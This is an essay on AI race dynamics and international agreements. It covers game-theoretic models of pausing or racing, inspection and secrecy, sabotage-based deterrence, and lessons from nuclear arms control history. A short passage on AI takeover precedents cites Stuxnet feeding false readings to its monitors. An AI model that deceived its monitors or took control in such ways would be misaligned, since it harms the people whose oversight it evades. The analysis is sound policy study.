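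Roussel and colleagues let the disaster be worse than defeat and ask how much worse it has to be. They measure the cost of losing control against the value of a safe victory, which they set at 1. A country can pause, which in their model means developing with complete safety, or race, which is faster but carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. When the two countries are level, the winner takes everything and the more capable country is very likely to win, their formulas give three results:

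- Below a cost of about 1.6, both countries race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game.
- Above about 8.9, each country pauses even if the other races.

If the loser received 30% of the benefit, the thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A believable promise to share the gains from AI could therefore partly reassure rivals.

A country that is ahead becomes more willing to pause, but its rival becomes less willing because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call it "Subversion" when only the leader pauses.

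The model supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. In it, a country that pauses can still win, so even when both pause, one of them eventually gets superintelligence safely. The model compares careful development with hasty development, so its thresholds do not apply to a ban expected to be permanent. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and Aguirre, one of its co-authors, campaigns for a halt. The model still refutes the claim that self-interested countries must always race, because one consistent counterexample is enough to refute it.

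### Inspection and secrecy

Countries rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though arming is expensive. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to the inspections used to verify such agreements. Inspections might solve the problem of trust, but an inspector who can confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

Their model has one country that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Secret arming does not pay if

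δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to build the weapon succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates by avoiding an arms race, all of which can go to reward compliance. G is the gain from having the weapon, k is the cost of trying to build it, and δ discounts the future. The left side is what a cheat expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain. A more powerful weapon, or one that a country can build faster, therefore requires closer monitoring, and superintelligence might be both more powerful and faster to build.

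Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed only violations, the two countries could always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. Enough inspectors would make cheating visible at once, and neither side would be worse off than without a deal. But when monitoring also reveals military secrets, the inspecting country may prefer to use them to attack, in which case the other country refuses to admit inspectors. No deal is possible if one side needs more monitoring to be reassured than the other can safely accept.

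By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes to make weapons of mass destruction, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors wanted access to the palaces where he lived and to the Special Security Office, which hid weapons programmes and also guarded him. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

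Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not their air and land forces. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so only inspectors could have verified a limit on aircraft, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks were. Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern in the Cold War, when most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help.

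The evidence on Iraq is strong because captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime. The wider test is weaker because Coe and Vaynman already knew whether a deal had followed when they chose the cases and judged how severe the trade-off was, and because officials who oppose a treaty for other reasons can always cite secrecy.

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be easier to inspect than AI in general. They rely on Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), which argues that arms control works best when inspectors can tell a technology's civilian and military uses apart and when the technology is not integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need unusually large data centres, which would stand out. But size alone would not show whether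 a data centre was training models or serving customers. They concede that inspection would become harder if developers spread training over many sites or found ways to train with fewer chips.

Coe and Vaynman suggest using a third party that both countries trust and that reports only whether each is complying. Without one, an AI treaty would require the United States and China to open some of their most valuable facilities to the country they fear most.

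### How long a deal could last

Discovering a violation helps the other country only if it still has time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time it would have. In the model, one country leads by six months, and the follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader's ideas. When the leader stops, the follower soon has less to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up. On this reasoning, Scher and colleagues' estimate of about six months is too pessimistic.

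If both countries pause but keep adding chips, however, the time to respond to cheating shrinks. Gan assumes that total computing power doubles every six months, so the later a country broke the agreement, the more chips it would have to catch up with. After two years it would need less than six months to reach the frozen frontier, down from 12 at the start. Both countries would have to monitor each other more closely to deter cheating, until monitoring cost more than the deal was worth. In Gan's main example this happens after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the deal would last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the two countries would have no reason to begin. Verified safety research by both countries would extend the deal from 18.9 months to 25.5.

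These figures come from a scenario that Gan took largely from the AI Futures Project, and they are not forecasts. They do show a weakness in the project's own proposal, Plan A, under which the United States and China would pause for five years. Gan counts only the financial cost of monitoring, so if Coe and Vaynman are right about secrecy, the deal would fail sooner. But the response time shortens because the stock of chips keeps growing, so a pause that also stopped both countries from adding chips could last much longer.

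In Gan's model, some domestic safety rules make the leading country less likely to cause a catastrophe but raise the risk for the world as a whole if the follower keeps racing. These rules slow the leader late in the race, when the follower can catch up and build very powerful systems of its own.

Another weakness of a treaty that relies on inspectors is that they can report a violation but cannot stop it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements by how much a country would improve its chance of winning the race by suddenly breaking one. A country that had kept all its chips and only promised not to misuse them could restart the race at once.

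*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. A disaster can happen only when the more advanced company's AI is ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, both companies race. If it is high, restraint is stable and steady racing is not. In between, either can happen. Greater patience and faster safety research favour restraint, although even very fast safety research does not rule out a race. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

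In this model's restrained outcome, the company that is behind always races until it catches up, while the leader waits. If countries behave the same way, China would have no reason to hold back until it had caught up, and American chip controls are meant to stop it from doing so. Gan's results point the other way, because evenly matched rivals have less time to react. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. It is therefore unclear from the models whether an American lead makes a deal easier.

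The models also differ on the effects of openness. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a company that stops cannot restart, and each company suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster comes. Learning sooner that a rival has stopped usually helps, but at intermediate levels of trust it can make things worse, because each company then loses little by waiting for the other to stop first. A partial improvement in monitoring could therefore delay a pause, even though very fast monitoring would support one.

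### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that countries would keep a voluntary moratorium. Armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, such as hacking, and without verification each side would suspect the other of secret work. Hendrycks and his coauthors propose relying on a threat instead. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any country that tried to dominate the others with superintelligence would expect them to sabotage its project before it was complete. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

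The threat escalates in steps. A rival's spies first find out what a project is doing. Insiders or hackers then quietly damage the training process so that the finished model performs badly. If that fails, the rival can openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply with cyberweapons, and after that it can use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think the big data centres are too hard to protect. Moving one underground would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and take years, during which the rival could sabotage construction. They conclude that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes relations between the leading AI powers, whether or not those powers realise it.

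The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side dares to attack because the other could destroy it in return. Hendrycks and colleagues borrow several Cold War precautions, proposing that governments make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. But nuclear retaliation follows an attack that has already happened, while a government would have to order sabotage based on a forecast of what a rival's computers would produce.

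Katzke and Futerman had made almost the same prediction a few months earlier. They expected a country to attack a rival's superintelligence project, and listed the resulting war among the dangers of racing. Hendrycks and colleagues instead hope that fear of an attack will stop anyone from starting such a project.

The worked game shows when a threat of sabotage would be believable. Suppose that sabotage always succeeds and leaves both countries with 5, but has a probability w of starting a war as costly as an AI disaster. Sabotage then gives 5 − 25w on average, and joining the race gives 5 − 25p. A government that could join the race would choose sabotage only if it thought war was less likely than an AI disaster. A government too far behind to join would get −20p on average without sabotage, so it would accept a risk of war of up to about 22% even if p were only 2%. The threat is therefore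 most believable from the country that is behind, which is currently China.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that a country should expect an attack if any rival considers its project an unacceptable risk, but they do not give an exact red line. The clearest trigger would be AI research with no people involved, but companies are approaching that point gradually as they hand more of the work to their models. A government might therefore attack too early or keep waiting for a clearer sign. To reduce this uncertainty, Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

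Detection is even harder if the most important advances come from better algorithms, which satellites cannot detect. Hendrycks and colleagues think spies could get into most AI companies by exploiting flaws in Slack or the iPhone. They also suggest, while admitting that the idea is speculative, that AI systems could one day ease the problem of secrecy by inspecting a rival's code and reporting only whether it broke the rules.

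Escalation is the most serious problem, because the countries involved have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues favour cyberattacks that leave little trace, since these are less likely to start a war. But secrecy also weakens deterrence, because a developer that blames a bad training run on a software fault does not learn that its rival is willing to attack. Governments can announce that they are willing to use sabotage while hiding particular operations, but their rivals may not believe them until an operation becomes public.

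*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assessed MAIM for the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the American government. Two of the three analysts have also worked on alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making America's AI industry more resilient, to discourage conflict without interrupting American progress. This is close to the opposite of MAIM, which depends on data centres remaining vulnerable. The rideout strategy and MAIM both draw on the Cold War, when the superpowers protected their missiles so that no first strike could destroy them all, but also agreed to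 leave their cities exposed.

Sabotage is compatible with a treaty. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement allows it as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and hope it will push governments towards verification. Both plans would end with inspections backed by a threat of force, but they differ over whether governments should sign an agreement first.

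### What the models leave out

Every model must take the probability of disaster as an input, and its result often follows from the value chosen. Roussel and colleagues' model, for example, uses 15%, a figure based on surveys of researchers' opinions. When a model has two stable outcomes, the mathematics does not determine which one real governments will reach.

Most of the models also have only two players. Roussel and colleagues defend this because the United States and China have most of the necessary chips and talent, but they expect that more players would make a pause harder. If ten countries could each build superintelligence, and each had an independent 5% chance of breaking a ban, the chance that at least one would break it would be about 40%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects to develop human-level AI in 37 countries.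 Few of them could have afforded the computing power that leading developers use now, so two players is a reasonable simplification for the next few years. It will become less reasonable if training costs keep falling.

People do not always behave like the players in a model, either. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a test in which pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and higher immediate rewards, but it added to a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players chose unsafe options partly because they had begun that way, because their opponents did, or because they feared falling behind. Their attitudes to risk did not fully explain their choices. The volunteers were not heads of government, and each bore only their own risk,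 whereas a real loss of control would threaten everyone.

A country does not have a single set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president faces an election every four years and may gain from a decision that harms the country later. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible because the rival is no longer sure what to expect. Governments that had relied on informal understandings may then want a written agreement with light monitoring as a precaution. Those that had expected to be deceived may take a chance on an agreement, but only with intrusive inspections.

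## How historical comparisons persuade, and how to test them

No model can give leaders the probability of disaster or a rival's true intentions, so they often rely on history. Ashton Carter, a former American secretary of defence, called historical reasoning the "dominant mental methodology of real policymakers" in a lecture quoted in *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024).

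A leader can use a single comparison with the past to judge what kind of situation this is, how much is at stake, what to do, and whether it is likely to work. The answers depend heavily on which comparison the leader picks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) mentions comparisons of AI with fire, first contact with aliens, climate change, aviation and nuclear fission, among others.

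| What a leader wants to know | If AI is like nuclear weapons | If AI is like aviation |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening? | Rival states are competing for a decisive weapon | A useful industry is growing and sometimes has accidents |
| What is at stake? | National survival | Passengers' lives and a share of the market |
| What should we do? | Deter rivals and negotiate limits | Test, certify and investigate crashes |
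| Will it work? | The superpowers never fought a nuclear war | Flying became very safe |

Someone who accepts either column has settled most of the argument before discussing AI itself. The aviation column also depends on an unstated assumption that people will be able to learn from the first serious accident. Flying became safe largely because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers fixed the problems they found.

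### The Vietnam decisions

When President Lyndon Johnson's government debated in 1965 whether to escalate the war in Vietnam, three precedents dominated the discussion. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France had let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and he soon wanted more, which suggested that giving way to an aggressor only encourages more aggression. In Korea, American troops had saved the non-communist South, but their advance into the North had brought China into the war. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese communist forces had beaten the French, who had once thought they could win too.

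*Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992) argues that these three comparisons can account for the choices the United States made. Khong used interviews with senior officials and declassified documents to show that the comparisons shaped how officials understood the problem, as well as how they justified their policy. Sceptics suspect that leaders choose a policy first and then look for history to justify it. Private documents are better evidence on this question than speeches, because their writers were not addressing voters. Still, an official who writes a memo usually wants to win an argument inside the government, and people interviewed years later know how the war ended.

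The government had a precedent for defeat available and escalated anyway. Leaders need both the right comparison and the judgment to give it the right weight. The historian Ernest May concluded in 1973 that policymakers tend to use the first comparison that comes to mind without checking whether it is relevant. Blair and colleagues also cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who complained that leaders seldom work out what caused the earlier outcome or look at several comparisons before choosing one.

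### What experiments have found

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested whether a resemblance could sway people even when it was irrelevant to the problem. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), he asked 42 political science undergraduates how to resolve an invented international crisis. The description included irrelevant details that recalled either Munich or Vietnam, and these changed what the students recommended. He found the same effect in people with more experience. When 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated imaginary players, they gave higher marks to players whose descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional.

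These samples are tiny, and undergraduates responding to an invented crisis are in a very different position from a president facing a real one. The crisis experiment also seems to have no published direct replication, although foreign policy scholars still cite it. It gives some reason to suspect that superficial resemblances matter, but it doesn't show how much they matter to heads of government.

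Newer and larger experiments have tested comparisons that a leader makes openly. Blair and colleagues ran three surveys with 4,444 Americans in 2023 and 2024. Respondents read about a crisis set in 2030 and the president's response to it. In one scenario, China had invaded Taiwan and the president proposed a strong military response, justifying it in some versions by recalling Munich. Across the surveys, the share of respondents who thought the president had chosen the best strategy was 7.4 percentage points higher when the president made a historical comparison than when the president gave no reason.

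Much of that effect may come from hearing any sensible reason. In the last of the three surveys, a recommendation from government experts did about as well as the Munich comparison, although an appeal to the president's gut feeling did worse. A leader can also apparently gain credit for knowing some history whether or not the comparison fits. The comparisons raised ratings of the president's qualities, such as competence and knowledge of history, by 14.2 points, but raised the policy's perceived chance of success by only 7.8.

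Not every comparison worked. In one scenario, the president ordered a limited strike on Iran's nuclear facilities and cited either the Vietnam War or the Philippine–American War as his reason for rejecting regime change. Neither comparison had a clear effect, probably because both were reasons to reject regime change rather than direct reasons to support the strike. Blair and colleagues treat this explanation as tentative. If it is right, campaigners who cite past disasters may persuade the public that AI is dangerous but not that a treaty is the answer.

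*When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (2022) found that exposure to supposed lessons of the past influenced people's predictions about current events. This effect is closer to a leader's own problem, but the predictions were about ordinary politics, so expecting the same of forecasts about superintelligence is an extrapolation.

### A test for comparisons

May later worked with Richard Neustadt, his colleague at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government, on ways to stop officials from rushing into a decision because the situation reminded them of a past one. In their main method, as War on the Rocks describes it, officials list what they know about the situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When someone offers a comparison, they list how it resembles the present case and how it differs. In NASA's outline of the method, officials define the problem and their objectives before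 they look at any comparisons, which makes a vivid precedent less likely to shape those objectives.

The lists are a good start, but any two events have countless likenesses and differences. Whether a comparison supports a prediction depends on a few further questions:

- Did the features that the two cases share cause the earlier outcome?
- Did the person who chose the example also count the failures?
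- Does a rival comparison fit equally well?

The Munich comparison from the Taiwan survey is a convenient test case. In both cases an authoritarian state claims territory partly on the grounds that the people there belong to the same nation, and outside powers have to decide whether to resist. Two differences are that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons and that Taiwan is an island. The concession at Munich failed because Hitler's ambitions went far beyond the territory he was demanding, so the comparison supports a military response only if China's ambitions also go far beyond Taiwan. An official using Neustadt and May's method would have to record that claim about China as a presumption, because the events of 1938 can't show what Chinese leaders want.

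Munich is also only one case in which concessions failed. Britain gave way to the United States in several disputes around 1900, and the two countries became close allies. How risky concessions seem to someone will depend on which of these cases they remember. The summer of 1914 is a warning against the opposite policy, because governments that were determined not to back down stumbled into a world war. If Munich and 1914 fit a crisis about equally well, neither should decide the policy.

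A policy can be right even if the comparison used to justify it fails the test. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, President Harry Truman thought of the unchecked aggression of the 1930s and sent troops. Neustadt and May considered his comparisons false but supported his initial decision, according to The New York Review of Books. Similarly, showing that AI is nothing like nuclear weapons would not in itself be an argument against an AI treaty, because the case for one might rest on other grounds.

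Differences between cases also matter for some questions and not for others. For example, uranium is radioactive, which helps inspectors find it, and computer chips are not. This difference seriously weakens any prediction, based on nuclear inspections, that an AI deal would hold, but it is irrelevant to whether leaders would recognise the danger.

### Precedents for the danger

People who fear superintelligence often point to cases where a small but more capable group took control of a much larger society. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec Empire with a small expedition and many local allies. In 1917 the Bolsheviks took over Petrograd's telephone exchanges, bridges and railway stations before their more numerous rivals could organise a response. The British East India Company began as a trading firm and ended up governing much of India. Others mention Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked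 Iranian centrifuges while feeding false readings to the people monitoring them.

These cases show that a cleverer minority can take over, which answers the objection that the idea is pure fantasy. They are much weaker evidence of how probable an AI takeover is, because a list of successful conquests leaves out the expeditions that starved and the coups that collapsed. In 1920, for example, rebel troops seized Berlin, but a general strike helped defeat them within days. Stuxnet shows how much damage software can do inside a factory, but people designed it and chose its target, so it is a precedent for misuse, not for loss of control.

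The cases also don't show whether governments could manage the danger, and some can even support the opposite conclusion. The British government took India away from the East India Company in 1858, but only after about a century of company rule and a huge rebellion, so an optimist and a pessimist could both cite the case. Predicting whether leaders will succeed requires cases in which leaders tried to control something dangerous, including the ones in which they failed.

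### Scholars and the nuclear comparison

Nuclear weapons are the comparison that AI scholars have worked out in most detail. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. She found them through academic databases, web searches and the works' own references, and sorted them by the problem they were trying to solve:

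- how scientists and governments handled a transformative technology in its early years
- how rival states can manage the risk of conflict
- what international institutions and agreements might do
- how national regulators can make a dangerous industry safer

"The nuclear analogy" is therefore a name for several comparisons, and success in one does not carry over to the others. A regulator can order a power company in its own country to close a reactor, but an American president has no such authority over China. Hatz finds the works on domestic regulation fairly optimistic, but they provide little evidence that rival governments can agree.

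Even scholars who study the same events draw different lessons from them. In the years before the atomic bomb, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their research on nuclear fission secret. Grace (2015) judged that his efforts had limited or ambiguous success but probably made physicists more aware of how others might use their work. Ord (2022) was more pessimistic because Soviet spies got into even the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. He concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will preserve their lead. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) thought secrecy could damage deliberation inside governments and trust between them. The three conclusions are compatible, but a politician could quote any one of them alone as the lesson of history.

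Critics often reject the nuclear comparison because AI is software, has countless civilian uses, and comes mainly from private companies. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even if the two technologies are very different. It gives scholars concepts they can adapt to AI, such as deterrence, and shows them what is unlikely to work. For example, many of the works discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and most of those stress that nobody could simply copy the agency. The comparison also makes radical ideas respectable. Zaidi and Dafoe found that between 1944 and 1951 powerful people seriously discussed putting atomic energy under international control, an idea that would normally have sounded naive.

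Hatz is right that a comparison does not have to be close to be worth making. But a concept or a bold proposal is not evidence that leaders will succeed, and the proposals of the 1940s failed. Her selection of works probably also favours her conclusion. She included only works that examine a nuclear case in enough depth and make recommendations for AI, and a critic who thinks the whole comparison is worthless has little reason to do either.

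She also notices that earlier works tended to focus on the 1940s, when the bomb was new or did not yet exist, while more recent ones tend to focus on the treaties and agencies that came later. She suggests that AI may be changing so fast that the most relevant part of nuclear history changes before researchers have finished studying it.

The hardest limitation to overcome is that there has been only one nuclear age. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that a single case is a weak basis for general lessons. Ord notes that history offers no direct way to see what would have happened otherwise. For example, we cannot rerun the Cold War without its treaties to see whether it would have ended in nuclear war.

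## What nuclear arms control achieved and how long it took

Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States offered to hand its atomic bombs to an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the terms, and it was another 26 years before the two countries first limited the missiles they aimed at each other. They later abolished a class of missile and got rid of tens of thousands of warheads, but the last treaty that capped their arsenals expired in February 2026. The period from 1963 to 1991, taken alone, gives a much better impression of leaders than the full history does.

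### The offer of 1946

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August. He urged both leaders to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and to negotiate before an arms race began. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made an impact, but he had mainly made Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk.

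After Hiroshima, Bohr's idea became government policy. In January 1946 the secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Its consultants, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspections alone would not be enough. They proposed a United Nations agency that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The agency would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would have a decisive advantage if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in the last stage, and the plan set no date for it to stop making more.

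President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress liked, to present the plan, and let him change it. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the committee. In June he told the UN's atomic energy commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005, Carnegie Endowment). Under his version, no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment, which might include atomic attack. The Soviet Union would also have to allow a survey of its resources at the start, before the United States revealed anything comparable.

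Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that disarmament should come first. Every country would destroy its atomic bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, and only the United States had any. The veto would stay, and each government would punish violators under its own laws. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, explained why Baruch's sequence was no better for Moscow. The Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and the Americans wanted it to give up that secrecy before they decided whether to proceed.

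In December, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The haggling continued until the first Soviet test in August 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952, according to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*.

Baruch was a poor choice of negotiator, and Truman soon regretted it, but Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a better one would have succeeded. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb, and Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Stalin would have seen monitoring close enough to reassure Washington as a threat to his survival, the same obstacle that Coe and Vaynman found in Iraq. Many American officials also thought failure would be acceptable, because they expected their nuclear monopoly to last many years.

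Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine success only if the world had been very different, for example if Stalin had died in 1945, if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equally strong, or if their leaders had been far more worried about an arms race. Their account of American policy is firmer than their account of Soviet policy, because historians have written much less about the Soviet side.

They also draw lessons for other powerful technologies. A frightening invention can win support for international control even from officials who usually care only about national power, but that support may be shallow. Baruch's team backed international control only on terms that required the United States to give up little, and by the middle of 1946 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. A leader's support for a ban is therefore weak evidence of commitment until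 the leader has to give something up for it.

Several generals favoured a preventive attack while the American monopoly lasted, and Bertrand Russell, a philosopher known as a pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten war. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute American restraint partly to a war-weary public and partly to ignorance of the Soviet programme, since credible intelligence about it could have prompted a war. American overconfidence may have both weakened the case for a deal and prevented an attack.

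### From the Cuban crisis to START

The superpowers had fewer than 20 nuclear bombs between them in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959. They signed their first agreements to reduce the danger only after nearly going to war.

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John Kennedy imposed a naval blockade. After nearly two weeks Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, agreed to withdraw the missiles, in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. Messages between the two men had taken hours to arrive, so in June 1963 their governments agreed to install a direct teletype link, the hotline.

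Two months later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Talks on a complete ban had dragged on since 1958, largely because the Americans wanted inspectors to check for underground tests and the Soviets feared spying. Once the negotiators left underground tests out, they finished in less than two weeks. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it did little to slow the arms race because both superpowers moved their testing underground.

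| Agreement | What prompted it | What it bound | Years after the first bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Slow messages during the Cuban crisis | No weapons; it gave leaders a direct link | 18 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | The Cuban crisis and public fear of fallout | Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | 18 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | French and Chinese tests, and fear that many others would follow | Members without nuclear weapons could not acquire them | 23 |
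| Missile agreements (SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty), 1972 | Rough parity and the cost of missile defences | The number of long-range missile launchers, for five years, and defences against missiles | 27 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | New missiles in Europe, then the Reykjavik summit | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 42 |
| START, 1991 | The end of the Cold War | 6,000 warheads, under the treaty's counting rules, and 1,600 missiles and bombers each | 46 |

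Counting from 1945 somewhat overstates how long the first limit took, because nobody had a long-range missile then. The Soviet Union first tested an intercontinental missile in 1957, and the first limit came 15 years later. That is still longer than ten years, the far end of the AI Futures Project's range for the arrival of superintelligence. Much of that time passed before both governments wanted a deal, but negotiating a complicated treaty was slow even when they did. The START talks opened in 1982 and took nine years.

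The 1972 agreements stopped both countries from adding launchers but not from fitting several warheads to each missile, which both did. By common estimates, the world's stockpile grew by more than half after 1972, to a peak of about 70,000 warheads in 1986. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* concedes that the agreements of this period did not really cut arsenals, but argues that they paved the way for treaties that did. That is plausible, since later negotiators inherited working methods and a habit of talking. But someone judging the process in 1985 would have seen a much larger arsenal after 13 years of negotiations.

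In November 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The next October, in Reykjavik, they discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* reports that the talks broke down over the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a missile shield. A few months later Gorbachev agreed to deal with intermediate-range missiles separately, and the two leaders signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. The two sides destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, and each let the other's inspectors into its bases.

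The world now has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, down more than 80% from the peak. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) gives estimates of roughly 4,000 each for the United States and Russia, with about 1,700 deployed on long-range missiles and bombers. The world total also includes other countries' weapons and retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

*New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) credits the cuts in nuclear arsenals to a series of treaties between Washington and Moscow. Kimball runs the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for such treaties, and the record only partly supports that claim. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 in 1967 and had shrunk by roughly a quarter by 1986, although no treaty required it to. In the autumn of 1991, President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev announced within days of each other that they would withdraw most of their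 short-range nuclear weapons, with no treaty or inspectors. Leaders deserve more credit for those cuts than formal arms control does.

### Leaders, circumstances and luck

Kennedy's military advisers wanted to bomb the missile sites in Cuba, and he refused. Khrushchev accepted a public humiliation to end the crisis. Different leaders might well have gone to war. But both men had helped cause the crisis, Khrushchev by sending the missiles in secret and Kennedy by backing a failed invasion of Cuba the year before.

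They did not fully control their own forces either. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American plane without permission from Moscow. The same day the US Navy dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain considered firing it. Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. If he was right, the peaceful ending is poor evidence that leaders can manage such crises reliably, because at least a third of them would end in war. The crisis does suggest that a narrow escape can make leaders act, since the hotline and the test ban followed in less than a year.

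Reagan recognised the danger of nuclear war well before he did much about it. Mint notes that he expressed a view close to the Geneva statement in a 1982 address, when he was still expanding America's arsenal. His biographers often date his change of outlook later, to late 1983, when a television film about nuclear war depressed him and a NATO exercise alarmed Moscow. By January 1984 he was publicly calling for serious talks with the Soviet Union.

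The best evidence that an individual leader mattered comes from the Soviet side. Reagan reached no major arms treaty with Leonid Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov or Konstantin Chernenko, who led the Soviet Union in turn during his first term. Gorbachev took power in March 1985 and signed one in less than three years. He admitted foreign inspectors, which Stalin would never have done, and agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the Americans. His predecessors had not made those concessions, although the arms race was a heavy burden on the stagnant Soviet economy under them too.

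Even willing leaders could make only the deals that circumstances allowed. In 1946 the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not, so any order of disarmament steps would have favoured one of them. By 1972, when they agreed to a freeze on missile launchers, their arsenals were roughly equal and each could count the other's silos by satellite instead of sending inspectors. It is hard to see how Kennedy and Khrushchev could have signed the same agreement ten years earlier, when a freeze would have preserved a large American lead. But parity and satellites were not enough to produce negotiated cuts. Both countries had them throughout the 1970s and early 1980s, while the Soviet build-up kept increasing the combined number of warheads.

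### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty restrain anyone?

In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Defense One's *What a Major Arms Control Treaty Teaches Us About the Iran Deal* (2015) presents it as proof that multilateral agreements can make the world safer. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain kept their arsenals and promised only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, so the treaty was easier for the superpowers to accept than limits on their own weapons would have been.

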